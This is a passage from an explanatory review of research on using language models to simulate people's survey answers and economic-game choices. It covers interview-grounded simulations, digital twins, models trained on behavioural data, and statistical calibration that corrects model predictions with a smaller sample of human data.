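A longer description doesn't necessarily help. Liu and colleagues reconstructed 12 classic studies with ten models, giving them no character, the bare role of a participant, a demographic profile, or a profile with an invented life story. They scored each model by the estimated probability that its answers and the human data supported the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. Profiles raised this score for nine of the ten models, but adding a life story brought no reliable further gain. In the four studies of strategic games, profiles didn't help either. The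 published scores there average 0.36 without a character, 0.36 with a profile and 0.31 with a life story. Because the life stories were invented, they contained no evidence of how real people play.

### Two hours of a person's own words

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses real people's accounts of their lives instead of invented ones. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their childhood, family, work and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played five economic games for real bonuses. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

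In a revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received a person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and predicted other answers from that person that it had not seen. In the table, an error of 0.2 in the games means, for example, predicting that a person would give $2 out of $5 when they gave $1.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
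| Commonest survey answer, or average game choice, for everybody | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

People repeated only 79.5% of their own survey answers, so a model shouldn't be expected to match them all. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency, a step called *normalization*. A model given both the interview and the survey scores 72.8 / 79.5, or about 92%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting the most common answer for everybody, with no knowledge of the individual, already scores 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%.

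It is more informative to ask how far the model gets from the commonest answer towards the person's own consistency:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%

On this scale, the interview alone scores 50% and the demographic profile only 5%. A score above 100% is possible. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time, so a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 90% of the time, more often than the person's own retest.

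In the games, the same interviews and survey answers didn't reduce the error at all. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. If so, what people say is a much better guide to what else they will say than to how they will act.

The model may also have had useful information but failed to apply it, since its predictions stayed close to those it made with no information about the person. Without that information, it predicted that people would send half the money in the trust game, pay half into the public good and always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Adding the interview and survey raised the first two averages only to 52% and 56%. People actually sent 68% and paid in 74%, so the model still underestimated their trust and cooperation in those games. Its predicted cooperation rate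 in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 70%, much closer to the human rate of 64%.

The games were also a weak test of whether people's habits show up in interviews, because perfect knowledge of those habits might have reduced prediction error only slightly. Park and colleagues trained a model on other participants' choices and gave it only each person's demographic profile. It predicted the same answer for everybody in each game, with an average error of 0.25. When participants played the games again, their own choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21.

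The interview and survey had a clearer effect on variety, raising the typical spread of the model's game choices from 26% of the human spread with a demographic profile to 55%. Since the errors didn't fall, the added variety doesn't seem to reflect which people were actually generous.

Even the human choices are an imperfect measure of conduct, because participants knew that only one of the five games would determine their bonus. In the experiments by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, people with a one-in-ten chance of receiving £5 gave about as much as people who received nothing. A one-in-five chance is better, but some participants may still have played as if the money were hypothetical.

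### Digital twins and new questions

A *digital twin* is a simulation of one particular person, usually built from a large record of that person's answers. Toubia and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of about 2,000 people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that twins built from these answers predicted people's responses to behavioural economics experiments 88% as accurately as people reproduced their own responses when asked again.

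In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (2026), Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on twins built from the same collection of answers. Park and colleagues report that, in those studies, twins given a person's full record did barely better than twins given only a demographic profile. The twins also stayed too close to the model's usual answers and appeared more knowledgeable and rational than the people they represented. The two results are compatible because a twin can reach a high normalized score by giving common answers that fit most people.

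Park and colleagues repeated several of these checks on their own simulations. When the model was given a person's interview and survey, its answers to the social survey matched the person's 73% of the time and matched the answers it gave when no particular person was described 64% of the time. When it was given only a demographic profile, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and the generic ones 75% of the time. Real self-reports can therefore make a model describe an individual rather than a stereotype. But the model had already seen answers related to many of the survey questions, and someone's opinion on one kind of public spending is a better clue to their opinion on another than to whether they will share $5.

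### Training on what people did

People's past choices should be better evidence of conduct than what they say in an interview. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' self-reports together with their survey answers and game choices. The trained model matched 75.2% of survey answers, up from 69.0% before training. Its error in the games was 0.24, the lowest of any simulation in the study.

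It did this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. It predicted that people would part with 90% of their money in both the trust game and the public goods game, but they sent 68% in the first and paid in 74% in the second. Such predictions can still score well on average error. Suppose 60% of people pay in everything and 40% pay in half, for an average of 80%. Predicting 100% for everybody gives an average error of 20 percentage points, while predicting the correct average of 80% gives an error of 24. Training on real choices can thus improve the score even as the predictions lose the variation between people and their average moves away from the human one.

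*Centaur* is the best-known model trained on behavioural data. Binz and colleagues (2025) built it by training a language model on data from many psychology experiments, as described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They tested it on participants and whole experiments left out of the training, and its success extended beyond the tasks it had seen. Hullman and colleagues quote them as concluding that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

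That claim is too broad to show how well Centaur would do in a dictator game. Psychology experiments also cover memory and learning, so a model can do well on average without predicting moral choices. Many experiments on moral choice ask only what people would do, and a model trained on thousands of such answers can still predict conduct poorly. The finding that Centaur lacked the chatbots' biases towards inaction and towards "no" has the same limit, because it rests on people's hypothetical choices.

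Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses from past social-science experiments. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reports that this training brought the model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of people's responses, and that the trained model outperformed GPT-4o by 15%. These relative gains don't show how much error remains. A fall in distance from 0.50 to 0.32, for example, would be a 36% improvement but would still leave a large gap.

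Teo doubts that prompts or training can close the gap in strategic games. Teo argues that people's choices combine the textbook solution with a correction that arises because people can't calculate everything, and that models retrieve only the textbook solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's equal splits in the dictator game were not the textbook solution.

Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) warn in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* that training on one kind of decision may also fail to help with another. They instead changed the prompt, first describing the experiment's design and then guiding the model's reasoning. In a purchasing game and a crowdfunding game, where players had to anticipate one another, four models including GPT-5 needed both kinds of help to behave like people. In a simpler task about consumer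 demand, describing the design was enough. These were commercial decisions, so the method remains untested on the conflict between self-interest and fairness. It also requires the researcher to already have a good idea of how people reason in the game.

### When the situation changes

A simulation is most useful when it can predict how people will react to something new. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulates how much more Americans give to a supporter of their own party than to a supporter of the rival one. The researchers had base models invent long life stories by answering interview questions, then matched the invented people to the real participants by demographics. They also stated the year of the original study in the prompt and filtered out implausible responses.

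With the base model Mistral Small, simulated players in a dictator game from 2014 gave their own side $0.72 more than the other side, compared with $0.67 for real people. But they gave too much overall, averaging $3.90 across the four combinations of parties, compared with about $3.18 for people. In a trust game from 2015, all four simulated averages were within 10 cents of the human ones. This is the closest match of averages in any of these studies of money games, and it suggests that life stories may help base models more than they helped the models tested by Liu and colleagues. Averages don't show whether the simulated choices varied as much as human ones or whether the model predicted individuals correctly.

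The match also depended on the method. Without the year and the filter, the simulated gap in the 2014 game was $0.33, and with the year alone it was $0.14. Moon and colleagues could compare each version with the known human result, but a researcher studying a new question would have no such result and might choose a version that is badly wrong.

They then used the simulation to investigate a disagreement between human studies. A dictator game from 2019 had found a gap of $2.40, and the researchers who ran it suspected that Americans had become more hostile to the other party. In the simulation, Moon and colleagues changed the year, the wording of the instructions and the group of participants separately. The later wording, which ended with a bold reminder of the other player's party, widened the gap by $1.18, while the later year widened it by $0.40. The change in wording is therefore a plausible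 explanation that nobody had tested. Researchers could now do so by giving both sets of instructions to people in the same year.

Chatbots tend to exaggerate such reactions. Park and colleagues also ran five experiments. In one, participants read that a nursing home employee had switched patients' medications either deliberately or by accident. With demographic profiles, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times as large as the human one. With the interview and survey, it was 4.9 times as large. The simulations ranked the five effects in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are too few to show that this holds generally. The model trained on people's responses got the typical size right, but it had learned from other participants in the same five experiments.

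### When can a simulation replace people?

Many researchers check a model against people in one setting and then trust it in another. Hullman and colleagues argue that this approach can suggest ideas but can't confirm a claim about human behaviour. The model may be recalling published results, and it may also produce effects that people don't show. They cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues (2025) covering 156 experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, its results would be almost useless for predicting whether people would show an effect.

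Even small errors can mislead. If a model overestimates Democrats' gifts by $2 and underestimates Republicans' by $2, its estimate of the average gift is right for a group with equal numbers of both, but its estimate of the difference between the parties is off by $4. A model can safely replace people only if its errors don't distort the quantity under study, and researchers can rarely confirm this without collecting the human data they hoped to avoid.

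Hullman and colleagues prefer *statistical calibration*, which combines many predictions with a smaller number of human choices. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

average prediction for everyone + average of (actual − predicted) for those who took part

Suppose a model predicts that 10,000 people would give $42 on average. A random 100 of them then play for real money and give an average of $31. The model had predicted $43 for those 100, which is $12 too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is $42 − $12, or $30. This method removes the model's overestimate even if researchers don't know whether it came from text or from later training.

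How much this reduces the number of human players needed depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals. If its errors had half the standard deviation of people's gifts, about a quarter as many human players would give the same precision. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone doesn't reduce the number at all. If it predicts $50, the formula becomes 50 + (31 − 50), which is just the $31 that the 100 people gave.
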